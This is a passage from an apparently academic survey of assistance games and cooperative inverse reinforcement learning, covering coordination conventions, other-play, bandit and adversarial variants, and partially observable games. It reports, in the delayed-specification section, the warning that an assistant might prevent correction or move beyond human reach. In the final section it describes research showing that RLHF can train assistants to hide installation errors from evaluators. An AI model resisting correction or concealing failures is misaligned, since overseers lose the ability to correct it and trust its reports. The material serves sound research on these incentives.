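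Under the reversed code, the pair would earn 2 + 88 × 0.75 = 68 if H never made one of each. H makes one of each between the cut-offs, which happens with probability 10/88 and then adds 2.5 on average, so the total is 68 + 25/88, or about 68.28. The natural code earns 69.27. The difference is small because H gives up only the chance to make two items she likes, while R's 90 items are usually the kind she prefers.

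Much more is lost when the players use different codes:

| H's policy | R's policy | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Natural code | Natural reading | 69.27 |
| Reversed code | Reversed reading | 68.28 |
| Makes the item she prefers | Ignores her and makes 50 of each | 51.5 |
| Natural code | Reversed reading | 24.8 |
| Reversed code | Natural reading | 23.9 |

If H uses the natural code and R the reversed one, then whenever H makes two of the same item, R makes 90 of the item she likes less. The pair earns less than half of what it would if R ignored her. In this game, using the same code matters far more than which code H and R use.

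R has three possible responses to three possible actions, so there are six possible one-to-one codes, including these two. All six lead to an equilibrium, with values from 68.28 to 69.27.

The table also shows roughly how sure R must be of H's code before it acts on what she makes. If H uses either the natural or the reversed code, R should follow the natural reading only if it thinks the natural code is more than about 60% likely. Between 40% and 60%, R does best to make 50 of each, whatever H makes.

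### Alternating best responses

A natural way to look for a good pair is to fix one player's policy, improve the other's, then swap and repeat. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this method, iterated best response, as one of the approximate methods that their reduction supports. The value can never fall, because the player whose turn it is could always keep the old policy:

V(πᴴ₀, πᴿ₀) ≤ V(πᴴ₁, πᴿ₀) ≤ V(πᴴ₁, πᴿ₁) ≤ …

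If neither player can improve the total by switching alone, the process has reached a Nash equilibrium and stops, even if the equilibrium is a poor one. For example, the total is 24.8 when H uses the natural code and R uses the reversed reading. If R adjusts first, it adopts the natural reading and the total rises to 69.27. If H adjusts first, she adopts the reversed code, the total rises to 68.28, and the search ends. Reaching 69.27 from there would require both players to switch at once, because a switch by either alone cuts the total to about 24.

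The players also have to take turns adjusting. If both adjust at once, each adopts the code that the other has just abandoned, and the total alternates between 24.8 and 23.9 forever. Garrido-Merchán similarly warns that players who learn independently and with some noise tend to settle on the equilibrium that is safer when each is unsure what the other will do, which may not be the one with the highest payoff.

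### Why computing an optimal pair does not solve the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result is limited, since a real assistant doesn't know which strategy the person is using. They leave the case of several optimal policy pairs to future work. In their conclusion, they call the coordination problem an important subject for research. This is the problem of how two independent actors arrive at policies that are best responses to each other.

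*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites Boutilier's *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (1999) for the coordination problem. Boutilier observed that coordination problems make it hard to value a situation, and therefore to tell which policy is optimal. Suppose the two friends from the earlier example can stay at home together, which is worth 6, or go separately into town, where meeting at the museum or at the station is worth 10. A central planner values the trip at 10. Friends who have no plan and each choose a place at random meet half the time, so the trip is worth 5 to them and they should stay at home. If they can try again every hour until they meet, with γ at 0.9, the trip is worth 5/(1 − 0.45), or about 9.1, and they should go.

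The value of the trip depends on how the friends coordinate. Boutilier therefore added the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the world, so that agents can account for it when planning and avoid a coordination problem that isn't worth the risk.

The solution concepts place different demands on the designer and on H:

| Concept | What the designer has to do | What H has to do |
|---|---|---|
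| Best response | Model H's policy and plan for R alone | Behave as the model predicts |
| Nash equilibrium | Find two policies that are best responses to each other | Know R's policy and respond to it as well as possible |
| Perfect Bayesian equilibrium | Also specify R's beliefs and responses after unexpected actions | Respond as well as possible even after something unexpected |
| Optimal policy pair | Find the best of all pairs | Follow her half of the same optimal pair that R follows |

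The requirement in the last row is hard to meet even for a perfectly rational H. In the kettle example, suppose H taps only for tea and R expects taps only for coffee. Each is following half of a different optimal pair, so R fetches the wrong tin every time.

### Teaching humans and pragmatic assistants

One proposal narrows the search to equilibria that resemble human teaching. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, H is pedagogic, which means that she takes into account what R will learn from her actions. R is pragmatic, which means that it interprets her actions as those of someone who does so. H is also noisily rational:

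π(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) π(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ)

The policy π depends on R's action because H sees what R is starting to do before she chooses. Q is the highest total reward the team can expect if H takes action aᴴ when R's belief is b. The definitions of π and Q are circular because H's choice depends on Q, Q depends on R's next belief, and that belief depends on how H chooses. A pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium is a solution in which H's choices, Q and R's beliefs are consistent with one another and R always picks the action with the highest expected Q.

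The main result comes from a simulated kitchen with four recipes. When β was 5, the team cooked the right meal 97% of the time in the pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium and 46% of the time when H acted as an expert and R used ordinary IRL. When H was perfectly rational, the rates were 100% and 71%.

This equilibrium concept still leaves a choice between codes. In the paper's example, a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Matching the colors seems obvious, but reversing them is also an equilibrium if R interprets the buttons that way. In such cases, people tend to converge on a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. The paper suggests that competent robots will need to take this into account.

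### One round of best responses

Lazarski and Fisac start from a particular human policy and stop after a few best responses. They define four players:

1. H0 pursues her goal as if she were alone.
2. R1 assumes that the human is H0, which makes it an ordinary IRL assistant.
3. H2 chooses her actions with R1's response in mind.
4. R3 interprets the human's actions as those of H2.

They prove that H2 and R3 form an optimal pair, in the limit of full rationality, if the game is action-separable. In such a game, H2 chooses actions for each goal that she would not choose for any other, and signalling the goal this way loses no reward compared with a team that knows the goal from the start. An algorithm can check both conditions in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions.

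In their example, H and then R each add one block to a tower of two. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A correctly placed block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. H0 always starts at the side for A, but for B she is equally likely to start at the side or on top. If R1's initial belief in A is b, seeing a block at the side raises it only to 2b/(1 + b). This is below 1/2 when b is below 1/3, so in that case R1 builds B whatever H does. H2 starts at the side for A and on top for B, so R3 can tell the shapes apart from one block and the team always earns the maximum of 2.

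One round of this reasoning need not lead to an optimal pair. It does in the office game, even though that game is not action-separable, because H sometimes gives up reward to inform R. H0 gives expert demonstrations, R1 responds with IRL, H2 adopts the cut-offs 41/92 and 51/92, and R3 has no reason to respond differently from R1.

The sequence reaches the natural code because it starts with an H who makes what she wants. Lazarski and Fisac describe H0 as an implicit model of what is salient to both players, and their convention as a kind of focal point. The sequence fails to produce a code when H0 has no preference among her signals. An H0 who acts as if she were alone has no reason to press either of the coloured buttons, so R1 learns nothing from them. H2 then has no reason to choose one button over the other, and R3 learns no more than R1 did.

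### Avoiding arbitrary conventions

A different line of research asks how to train agents that can work with partners they have never met. The usual method, self-play, trains both players together, and they often develop private conventions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed training each agent with a partner whose conventions may have been scrambled. Let Φ be the set of relabellings of states, actions and observations that leave the game unchanged. Other-play looks for the pair that maximizes

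average over φ in Φ of V(π¹, φ(π²))

where φ(π²) is the partner's policy after relabelling.

For example, suppose two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and get 1 with their training partner, but only about 0.11 on average with a stranger. Agents trained by other-play choose the tenth lever because it is the only one that can't be swapped with another without changing the rewards.

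Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Agents from a standard self-play method scored about 24 with their training partners but 2.5 with independently trained ones. Other-play raised the score with independently trained partners to 15.3. In a small test with 20 human partners, the best other-play agent averaged 15.75 points and a leading self-play agent averaged 9.15.

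Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that other-play can itself leave agents with a choice between equally good plans. In their example, two agents each pull one of two levers, twice, and earn 1 for each match and −1 for each mismatch. Neither lever stands out, so they choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either plan earns an average total of 0.5, but if one agent plans to repeat and the other plans to switch, the average is −0.5.

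Treutlein and colleagues prove that a shared rule for breaking such ties makes other-play optimal in their formal version of the problem. They find this unsatisfactory, because agreeing on an arbitrary rule in advance is what the research was meant to avoid. They suggest a new version of the problem, in which designers may share general ideas for an algorithm but not code or random seeds, and say they cannot yet define it formally.

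Later work tries either to do without a given list of relabellings or to extend it. Hu and colleagues had tried reasoning in levels, like the steps from H0 to R3, and found that it coordinated badly in Hanabi. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), Cui, Hu and colleagues obtained competitive results by training all the levels at the same time, without any information about symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends the class of symmetries to include equivalences other than relabellings.

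Other-play would choose the natural code in the office game. The only relevant relabelling swaps staples with paperclips throughout, including in the meaning of θ. Both the natural and the reversed code are unchanged by this swap, and the natural one earns more. Other-play could not solve the button problem, because swapping the two buttons leaves the rewards unchanged and so makes pressing blue for blue equivalent to pressing blue for red. A person would use the colours, but other-play ignores such labels by design. It is suited to partners who share only the rules of the game, and people usually share much more.

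### Planning for a pair or responding to a person

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that if we could accurately predict what people will do, coordinating with them would only require learning a best response. H would then not have to agree to anything, read instructions or know that R is reasoning about her. However, they point out that most research on predicting human decisions covers very simple settings, such as small one-shot games.

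As the kettle example shows, even an accurate model of H can limit what R achieves, because R then treats her present behaviour as fixed. Treutlein and colleagues make a similar point with the ten levers. If R expects partners trained by self-play, its best response is to pull one of the nine equal levers, but it will usually fail. Agents designed to coordinate with strangers would both pull the tenth and earn 0.9. People also adapt to a machine they use often, as Javdani's participants did with the robot arm, which makes a model of their earlier behaviour inaccurate.

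The case against planning for a pair is that H may not play her part. Lazarski and Fisac mention the objection that pragmatic assistants are more sensitive to errors in the human model, in particular about whether the person means to teach. Their block game can put numbers on it. Suppose R starts with a belief of 0.2 in shape A. The average rewards, calculated from the rules of the game, are:

| | H acts as if alone (H0) | H teaches (H2) |
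|---|---|---|
| R1, which expects H0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| R3, which expects H2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

If H wants B and acts as if she were alone, she starts at the side half the time, and R3 infers that she wants A. With these numbers, R3 is the better assistant only if more than half of its users teach.

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant is more responsive to what H does, regardless of how accurate its model of her is, and that this gives her more control over the result. With R1, an H who wants A can't get it by any action, whereas with R3 she can get either shape once she knows how R3 interprets her first block. The argument is strong for users who know or can find out how R responds, but weak for a first-time user who wants B and happens to place her block at the side.

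Planning for a pair of policies therefore makes most sense when the designer can publish or teach R's half, when the pair relies on signals people would choose anyway, or when the same person will use R often enough to learn its responses. For brief encounters with strangers, a best response to a model based on real behaviour is safer, especially where misreading a signal does more harm than ignoring it. If R can't tell which kind of user it has, it can keep a belief about that too, as De Peuter and Kaski's assistant does about its user's biases.

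## Later definitions under the name assistance games

Later definitions differ on whether an assistance game is a problem for two players or one. Laidlaw and colleagues define it as a Markov game between a human and an assistant, and Lazarski and Fisac define solving it as finding a strategy for the team. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) calls it a POMDP, which has a single decision-maker. Other versions change who knows θ, when R learns it, who commits first or whether the players want the same thing.

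### A human policy given in advance

The single-agent reading comes from Shah and colleagues' *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). As Turner and colleagues restate it, a fully observable assistance game M has these parts:

⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, s₀, γ, ⟨Θ, r_θ, D⟩⟩

Here s₀ is a fixed starting state and D is a probability distribution over Θ. Together they replace the joint prior P₀ of the 2016 definition, so the starting state can no longer be evidence about θ. The human policy πᴴ is specified separately, and the problem to solve is the pair ⟨M, πᴴ⟩. A solution is a policy for R that is a best response to πᴴ. As in the hidden-goal MDP, H teaches only if the designer has included teaching in πᴴ, but the designer doesn't have to rely on H adopting her half of an optimal pair.

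A game is communicative if H's actions don't affect the transitions, so that T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) is the same for every aᴴ. The cooking game is not communicative, because when H prepares a tomato, she adds an ingredient as well as giving R a hint. The game would be communicative if R did all the cooking and H could only call out words. In the office game, H gave up a little immediate reward to inform R. She never has to do this when talking is separate from working and doesn't reduce the reward. Turner and colleagues ensure that talking doesn't reduce the reward by making the reward depend only on the state.

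Shah and colleagues also defined a partially observable form, which *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) takes as its starting point.

### A reward revealed all at once

If H can describe her reward function at no cost, she might as well do so immediately. Turner and colleagues ask what R should do if she will describe it later. In their delayed specification game, H's actions are

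Aᴴ = ℝ^S ∪ {do nothing}

which means that she either states a complete reward function, with one number for every state, or does nothing. She states the true one at a random time that doesn't depend on anything R does. Until then, R has no way to learn about θ.

The motivation is to avoid side effects. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room may break furniture on the way. Its designer can correct the objective afterwards, but the furniture will still be broken. Turner and colleagues also give the example of an empty restaurant, which should prepare for a range of orders before the first customer arrives.

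Once H has spoken, R faces an ordinary MDP. Turner and colleagues prove that the value of R's behaviour before that point has two components. One is the average reward r̄ that R collects while it waits. The other is R's ability to achieve whatever reward function H then reveals, which they call POWER:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[ V\*_θ(s) − r_θ(s) ]

V\*_θ(s) is the best value R can achieve from state s if it knows θ. The formula subtracts the present reward, which R can no longer change, and the factor in front converts the discounted total into an average per step.

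The problem becomes much simpler if H has the same probability p of speaking at every step. Until she speaks, R can follow the optimal policy of an ordinary MDP with the reward

r′(s) = (1 − p) r̄(s) + p E[ V\*_θ(s) ]

and the discount factor (1 − p)γ.

For example, suppose R is in a hall with two one-way doors. Behind one it can serve only coffee, and behind the other only tea. Serving the right drink earns 1 per step, while serving the wrong drink or waiting earns 0. H wants coffee with probability 0.6, and γ is 0.9. The coffee room is worth 10 if H wants coffee and 0 if she wants tea, so its expected value is 6. Being in the hall when H speaks is worth 9, because R loses only one step going through the right door. If H speaks with probability p at each step, waiting in the hall until she does is worth 9p/(0.1 + 0.9p), which is more than 6 if p is above 1/6. If p is below 1/6, R should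 go through the coffee door. As the expected delay grows without limit, R can do no better than maximize r̄, like the assistant in the deployment phase of the apprenticeship game.

The model leaves out the possibility that R protects its options by avoiding correction, because R has no influence over when H speaks. Turner and colleagues warn that a real assistant might stop people from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current objective, or move so far away that they can't easily reach it.

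### A human who is still learning what she wants

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, drop the assumption that H knows θ. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, in which a player repeatedly chooses among N options ("arms") with unknown average rewards. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. H asks for an option hₜ.
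2. R chooses an option aₜ, which may be a different one.
3. H sees which option R chose and receives the reward rₜ. R does not see the reward.

The policies are therefore

hₜ = πᴴ(a₁, r₁, …, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁) and aₜ = πᴿ(h₁, a₁, …, hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, hₜ)

and θ appears in neither. The aim is to minimize regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best option every time.

Chan and colleagues wanted a model of people who are still finding out what they like. A machine that assumes people already know what they like will treat their experiments as preferences. Suppose H knows that she enjoys her usual tea on half of all mornings. She tries a new tea, which she would enjoy on 80% of mornings, but happens to get a bad cup. If she always asks for the tea with the best record so far, she will ask only for the usual one from then on. An assistant that serves her most frequent request will soon serve only the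 usual tea as well, so neither of them will learn that she would enjoy the new one more often.

Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of trap can occur with an assistant that copies the most frequent request. They also prove that an assistant can avoid it by occasionally serving every option, less and less often over time. The average regret then falls to zero if H asks for the option with the best record more often than any other.

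They found that a human who learns better on her own doesn't always make a better team with the robot. Suppose H chooses between two teas, which please her on 80% and 40% of mornings, and follows the rule "win-stay, lose-shift". After a good cup she asks for the same tea, and after a bad cup she asks for the other. On her own, she drinks the better tea on 75% of mornings in the long run and enjoys 70% of her cups. She never improves, because she bases each choice only on the last cup.

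With R's help, the same rule is ideal. R knows which tea it served yesterday, so it can infer from her request today whether she liked that tea. R can keep the records she doesn't and choose as well as the best possible learner who sees every reward. A more sophisticated learner may be harder to help if her requests reveal less about her experience.

The experiments were simulations with four options and 50 rounds, and had no human participants. The best learning strategy without help had a regret of 3.2, and win-stay, lose-shift with help had a regret of 3.5. Chan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to approximate training. When the assistant wrongly assumed that H already knew the best option, four of the five learning strategies did worse with help than alone.

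The advantage of win-stay, lose-shift depends on R's power to override H's requests, which means the requests serve only to communicate. In a variant where H and R take turns choosing, H's choices also determine the reward, and the strategy is less attractive. In both cases, R can do well only if H's behaviour is informative. To choose the best of N options with an error rate of at most f, R needs H's requests to carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which option is best. For 1,024 options and an error rate of 10%, this is 8 bits, the most that eight yes-or-no answers can convey.

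The change also weakens the reduction to a single-agent problem. A coordinator's decision rules stay the same size throughout a CIRL game, but in the assistive bandit they grow because H receives new private information in every round. If each reward is either 0 or 1, ten rounds can produce 1,024 different sequences of rewards, and a general decision rule for H needs an entry for each.

### An assistant that commits first

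In the office game, H needed to know how R would respond to her. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) makes this knowledge part of the rules. At the start of each episode, R commits to a policy πᴿ, which H sees before responding with a policy πᴴ(πᴿ). R then observes either her whole policy or only her actions in that episode, but never the rewards.

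R's commitment in effect designs an environment for H. Her actions now lead from state to state with probabilities

T′(s, aᴴ, s′) = Σ πᴿ(aᴿ | s) T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′)

where the sum is over R's actions. If R unlocks doors in a building, for instance, its policy determines the maze that H has to walk through. An assistant that varies the maze can learn more about where she wants to go.

When H always responds optimally, R loses nothing by committing first, because both players want to maximize the same total reward. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove a new result about learning. If R's policies can produce all possible transition probabilities, then for some policy, H's optimal response is consistent only with her true reward function and rescaled or shifted versions of it.

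The coffee drinker from the first section, who values coffee at 1, tea at 0.9 and water at 0, shows why R can learn so much by controlling transitions. R could set up two rooms, each with a button for tea and a button for a gamble between coffee and water. The gamble gives coffee with probability 0.89 in the first room and 0.91 in the second. She will choose tea in the first room and the gamble in the second, so R can infer that she values tea between 0.89 and 0.91.

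R usually can't pick the ideal policy in advance, because the choice depends on the reward function it is trying to discover, but it can check any particular guess in a single episode. Kleine Büning and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that R can create any environment, but they add that R often doesn't need to identify the reward function so precisely.

They tested a weaker form of control in a simulated 7 × 7 maze. R could unlock two doors at each step, and H steered a cart towards three rewards that only she could locate. After a few episodes, R's regret was significantly lower than with an IRL method given H's response to only one maze. When H was noisily rational, watching her in new mazes was more useful than watching her repeatedly in the same one.

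Planning is harder when H is noisily rational, because there may be no policy for R that is best from every starting state. Suppose H stands at a junction and chooses between a path worth 1 and a side room worth 0, with β equal to 2. She takes the path 88% of the time, for an average reward of 0.88. If R commits to helping her in the side room, the room becomes worth 0.2, but she also enters it more often, and the average falls to 0.87. R should therefore commit to helping if she starts in the side room, but not if she starts at the junction. Standard planning methods build one policy that is best from every state, so they can't be used here without changes. Kleine Büning and colleagues offer approximate algorithms instead.

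### Opposed payoffs

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) replaces CIRL's shared reward with opposing rewards. An attacker who knows θ receives r(s, a, d, s′; θ), where a and d are the two players' actions, and a defender who doesn't know θ receives −r(s, a, d, s′; θ). The application is computer security, where an intruder may want to steal payment details or shut down a system, and the defender has to protect the network without knowing which.

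The rest of the game is almost identical to the one Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined, so any result that holds in both games must depend on the one-sided information, not on the common payoff.

The belief update is such a result. Its formula is the same as R's, with the attacker's strategy in place of H's policy. In games where both players have private information, each may need beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on without end. Here the attacker knows everything the defender knows, so the regress never starts. The value of the game depends only on s and b, and one can calculate it one round at a time:

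v(s, b) = max min E[ r + γ v(s′, b′) ]

The maximum is over the attacker's rules, which specify how to act for each θ, and the minimum is over the defender's choices.

The reduction to a POMDP, by contrast, needs the common payoff, since a coordinator can't choose for two players who want opposite things. The defender also has trouble updating its belief, because the formula requires the attacker's strategy, which the attacker has no reason to disclose. Zhang and colleagues solve this with a "dual" game, in which the attacker chooses θ and receives an extra payoff ζ(θ) for that choice. The defender tracks the values ζ instead of a belief, and can update them from the attacker's actions alone. The resulting strategy is also an equilibrium strategy in the original game.

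The value of information also changes sign when payoffs are opposed instead of common. H expects a payoff of 0.5 if R has to guess between coffee and tea, and 1 if R knows which she wants. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a thief and a guard each go to either a museum or a gallery. The thief earns θ at the museum and 1 − θ at the gallery, or half as much if the guard is there. If θ is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3 and they play for one night, the thief expects 1/2 when the guard doesn't know θ and only 1/3 when the guard does. The informed player's value is convex in the other player's belief when payoffs are common, so H gains on average when R learns more, and concave when payoffs are opposed, so the thief loses on average when the guard learns more.

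Zhang and colleagues use a two-night version to show why the guard should keep learning during the game. In old records θ is 1/3, but it is now 2/3. A guard who trusts the records watches the gallery on both nights, and the thief earns a total of 4/3 at the museum. A guard who starts with no assumption tosses a coin on the first night, sees the thief at the museum and watches there on the second night. The thief earns 1/2 on the first night and 1/3 on the second, for a total of 5/6.

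This calculation assumes that the thief reveals his preference on the first night. With the same payoffs, he could instead go to the gallery first and earn 1/4 on average. If the guard concluded that he prefers the gallery and watched it on the second night, the thief would earn another 2/3 at the museum, for a total of 11/12. He gives up reward to mislead the guard, just as H gives up reward in the office game to inform R. A guard who expects this can't assume that the thief's first choice shows his preference, and may have to keep choosing partly at random. In a CIRL game, H and R never need to choose at random to play optimally.

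Zhang and colleagues found that, on randomly generated networks, attackers earned less against defences that learned during the game than against defences based on past attacks. They suggest this is probably because deception has limits, since the attacker must eventually pursue his real goal.

Some versions also include several humans with different rewards, so the designer has to decide how much weight each person's reward should have in R.

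The table compares these versions with the original. It includes the partially observable game and the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, in which H may want something different in each round.

| Version | Who knows θ | What the players observe | Whose payoff counts | Solution concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL game | H | Both see all states and actions | Shared | Optimal policy pair |
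| Assistance game with a given human policy | H | Both see all states and actions in the fully observable form | Shared | R's best response to πᴴ |
| Delayed specification | H, and R once she reveals it | Both see all states; R sees nothing informative about θ until H speaks | Shared | R's best response to H's reporting rule |
| Assistive bandit | Nobody at first; H learns from rewards | H sees the rewards; R sees only her requests and its own choices | Shared | R's best response to H's learning strategy |
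| Stackelberg version | H | H sees R's policy; R sees H's policy or her actions | Shared | R's best commitment, given how H responds |
| Zero-sum version | The attacker | Both see all states and actions | Opposed | Nash equilibrium |
| Partially observable game | H | Each player receives separate observations of the state | Shared | Optimal policy pair |
| Repeated game | H, for each round's θ | R sees H's action before it responds | Shared | Low regret compared with the best policy pair in hindsight |

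## Partial observability and the incentive to withhold observations from the human

In a CIRL game, both players see the full state, so R can be wrong only about θ, and H has nothing to learn from R. Real assistants often work where people can't watch them. For example, R might install software on a remote machine while H sees only a log. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld, Conitzer and Russell ask whether an assistant that shares H's payoff would ever have a reason to keep information from her, and they find three.

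### Separate observations

A partially observable assistance game has all the parts of a CIRL game and three more:

- Ωᴴ, the set of observations that H might receive;
- Ωᴿ, the set of observations that R might receive;
- O(oᴴ, oᴿ | s′, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that H observes oᴴ and R observes oᴿ after their actions lead to state s′.

Each player's policy now depends on that player's own past observations and actions, and H's also depends on θ. Neither player sees the other's action unless an observation reveals it. A CIRL game is the special case in which both players always observe the new state and both actions. Since O depends on aᴿ, R can affect what H sees as well as what happens in the world.

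When H and R both have private information, CIRL games lose the structure that made them easier to solve. In the fully observed game, as Lazarski and Fisac note, H can calculate R's belief. Here she can't, because she doesn't know what R has observed. Each agent's best action may depend on what it believes the other has observed.

The imaginary coordinator can still plan for both players, but H's decision rules now grow with every round, as they do in the assistive bandit. R needed no decision rule in a CIRL game, but it now needs one that grows in the same way. Any two-agent Dec-POMDP is a partially observable assistance game in which θ has only one possible value, so finding an optimal policy pair is NEXP-hard in general.

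### Comparing what two observations reveal

To define withholding, Emmons and colleagues compare how much H could learn from different observations, using an ordering that the statistician David Blackwell introduced in the early 1950s. Under this ordering, one signal is at most as informative as another if a person who saw only the second could produce the first by adding noise.

Let P(o | s) and P̂(o | s) be the probabilities of observation o in state s under two signals. P̂ is at most as informative as P if there is a random rule F such that, in every state s, drawing an observation from P and applying F to it gives the same probabilities as P̂. The same F has to work in every state because the person adding the noise may not know the state. P is strictly more informative if there is also no such rule that turns P̂ into P.

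For example, suppose two gauges show whether a tank is full, one with 90% accuracy and the other with 80%. Reversing the first gauge's reading one time in eight makes it right with probability 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8, which reproduces the second gauge. No added noise could turn the second gauge into the first. Many signals can't be ranked. A log that shows only whether an installation worked can't be turned into one that shows only how long it took, or the reverse.

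An action by R interferes with H's observations if R has another action that affects the state and the immediate reward in the same way but gives H a strictly more informative observation, whatever action H takes. A policy interferes at the action level if it ever takes such an action. The requirement of equal effects excludes cases where informing H would hinder the task. For example, R is not interfering if it skips a report because writing it would delay the job.

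The definition compares single observations and ignores what H already knows. Suppose H knows which version of Linux a machine runs. Preventing her from seeing it again may count as interference, but replacing useful news with the Linux version does not if R has no way to show her both. Emmons and colleagues consider these defects minor because they don't affect the paper's results.

### When revealing errors is optimal

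An assistant has no need to interfere with H's observations unless it knows something H doesn't. In the paper's example, R tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics processors, on a remote machine where logging is off. This works half the time. R can install CUDA with logging off, or turn logging on first so that H sees whether the installation worked. H then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Not running it earns 0.

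With logging off, running the experiment has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so H doesn't run it and the pair earns 0. With logging on, she runs it only when the installation has worked, and the pair earns 0.5 on average. R should therefore turn logging on, even though the logs will show her a failure half the time.

The result contrasts with earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training an AI model on human evaluators' comparisons of its outputs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses a similar installation task in which the evaluators see only the log, and the assistant can keep error messages out of the log by redirecting them. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, an evaluator can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried it, failed and hid the error. When evaluators are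 not suspicious enough, RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors.

RLHF can also reward showing evaluators too much. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log. If evaluators tend to assume that an empty log means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to produce long logs that the evaluators would prefer not to read.

In both examples, training rewards the assistant for how well its work appears to have gone. In an assistance game, R's payoff depends on how well the work actually went, so an error that H can't see still reduces the payoff. Emmons and colleagues describe RLHF as one algorithm for playing an assistance game. The incentive to hide errors comes from RLHF, since optimal play in their logging example reveals the errors.

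Their first theorem generalizes the example. If R has no private information, meaning that H could work out from her own observations everything R observes, then some optimal policy pair involves no interference at the action level.

The proof starts with an optimal pair in which R interferes, and replaces each interfering action with its more informative alternative. H can then apply the noise rule F to her observations and act on the result as she did before, so the new pair earns as much as the old one. She knows when to add the noise because she has seen everything R has, so she can work out when it would have interfered. She would have no reason to add noise in practice, but because she could, the extra information can't make the pair worse off.

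### Hiding software versions to show which ones work

The theorem no longer holds if R knows something H doesn't. Suppose H asks for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. There are ten versions, but only some are available, and only some of those are compatible with her other software. R can see which are compatible but can't tell her. It can only remove versions from the list before she sees it. H then installs one version. The reward is 1 if that version is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

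R has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 actions, one for each set of versions it could hide. Every action except hiding nothing is an interfering action, because H could produce the shorter list from the full one by crossing out the same entries. Yet R should hide every incompatible version, because then whatever H picks from the list will work and the pair always earns 1.

If R hid nothing, H would have to guess among the available versions. In the paper's formal version of the game, every combination with at least one usable version is equally likely, and H would succeed with probability 512 × 1,023 / (4¹⁰ − 3¹⁰), or about 53%. Hiding nothing is R's only alternative to interfering, so every optimal pair in this game involves interference at the action level.

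H doesn't need to understand what R is doing. She can treat the list as complete and install anything on it. Emmons and colleagues call this observing naively, meaning H's policy is a best response to some assistant that never interferes. The result therefore doesn't depend on an elaborate code that real people probably wouldn't use.

R hides versions only because it has no better way to communicate. The paper's next theorem assumes a free channel from R to H that can carry everything R observes. At least one optimal policy pair then has no action-level interference, because R can leave the list alone and tell H which versions are compatible. If R and H shared all their private information with each other, planning would also be easier, because the Dec-POMDP would in effect become a POMDP.

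Emmons and colleagues give two reasons why an assistant that can send text messages, as most already can, may still have an incentive to withhold observations. First, reading messages takes H time and effort, while the theorem assumes a channel that takes neither. A search tool that displayed every result it had rejected, with reasons, would withhold nothing, but few people would read it all. Second, the theorem requires H to understand what R sends and act on it reliably, and Emmons and colleagues expect that people and assistants will sometimes misunderstand each other.

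### Interfering actions in an informative policy

Hiding information can help a team, which may seem odd. When one person decides alone, more information never lowers the best reward she can achieve, because she can always ignore it. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2026) describes a classical result, related to Blackwell's work, that extends this to teams. Giving the other members more information harms nobody if everyone shares the same goal, but it can do harm if their goals conflict.

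The explanation is that an action can carry information through the rule behind it. Suppose two versions are available and exactly one of them works, with equal probability. R might follow either of two policies:

- Hide the version that doesn't work. H sees one version and can be sure that it works.
- Always hide version 1. H sees version 2 every time and learns nothing about whether it works.

R might hide version 1 under either policy, and the action itself only removes an entry from the list. But under the first policy, H can infer from the missing entry that version 1 is incompatible, which the full list would not have shown her.

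Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which compares policies instead of actions. R's policy interferes at the policy level if, at some step, a different rule for choosing R's action from its observations would have the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but give H a strictly more informative observation, whatever her policy is.

Hiding the incompatible versions does not interfere in this sense. H no longer learns which incompatible versions are available, but she does learn that the versions still listed are compatible. Neither the filtered list nor the full list can be produced from the other by adding noise, so neither is more informative.

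The paper also gives a thermometer example. By default, H sees a random number between −20 and 0 if it is cold outside and between 0 and 40 if it is warm. R has better information about the weather and can replace this number with any other. If R always replaces it with its own estimate of the temperature, every replacement is an interfering action, yet H knows more about the temperature than she would have by default.

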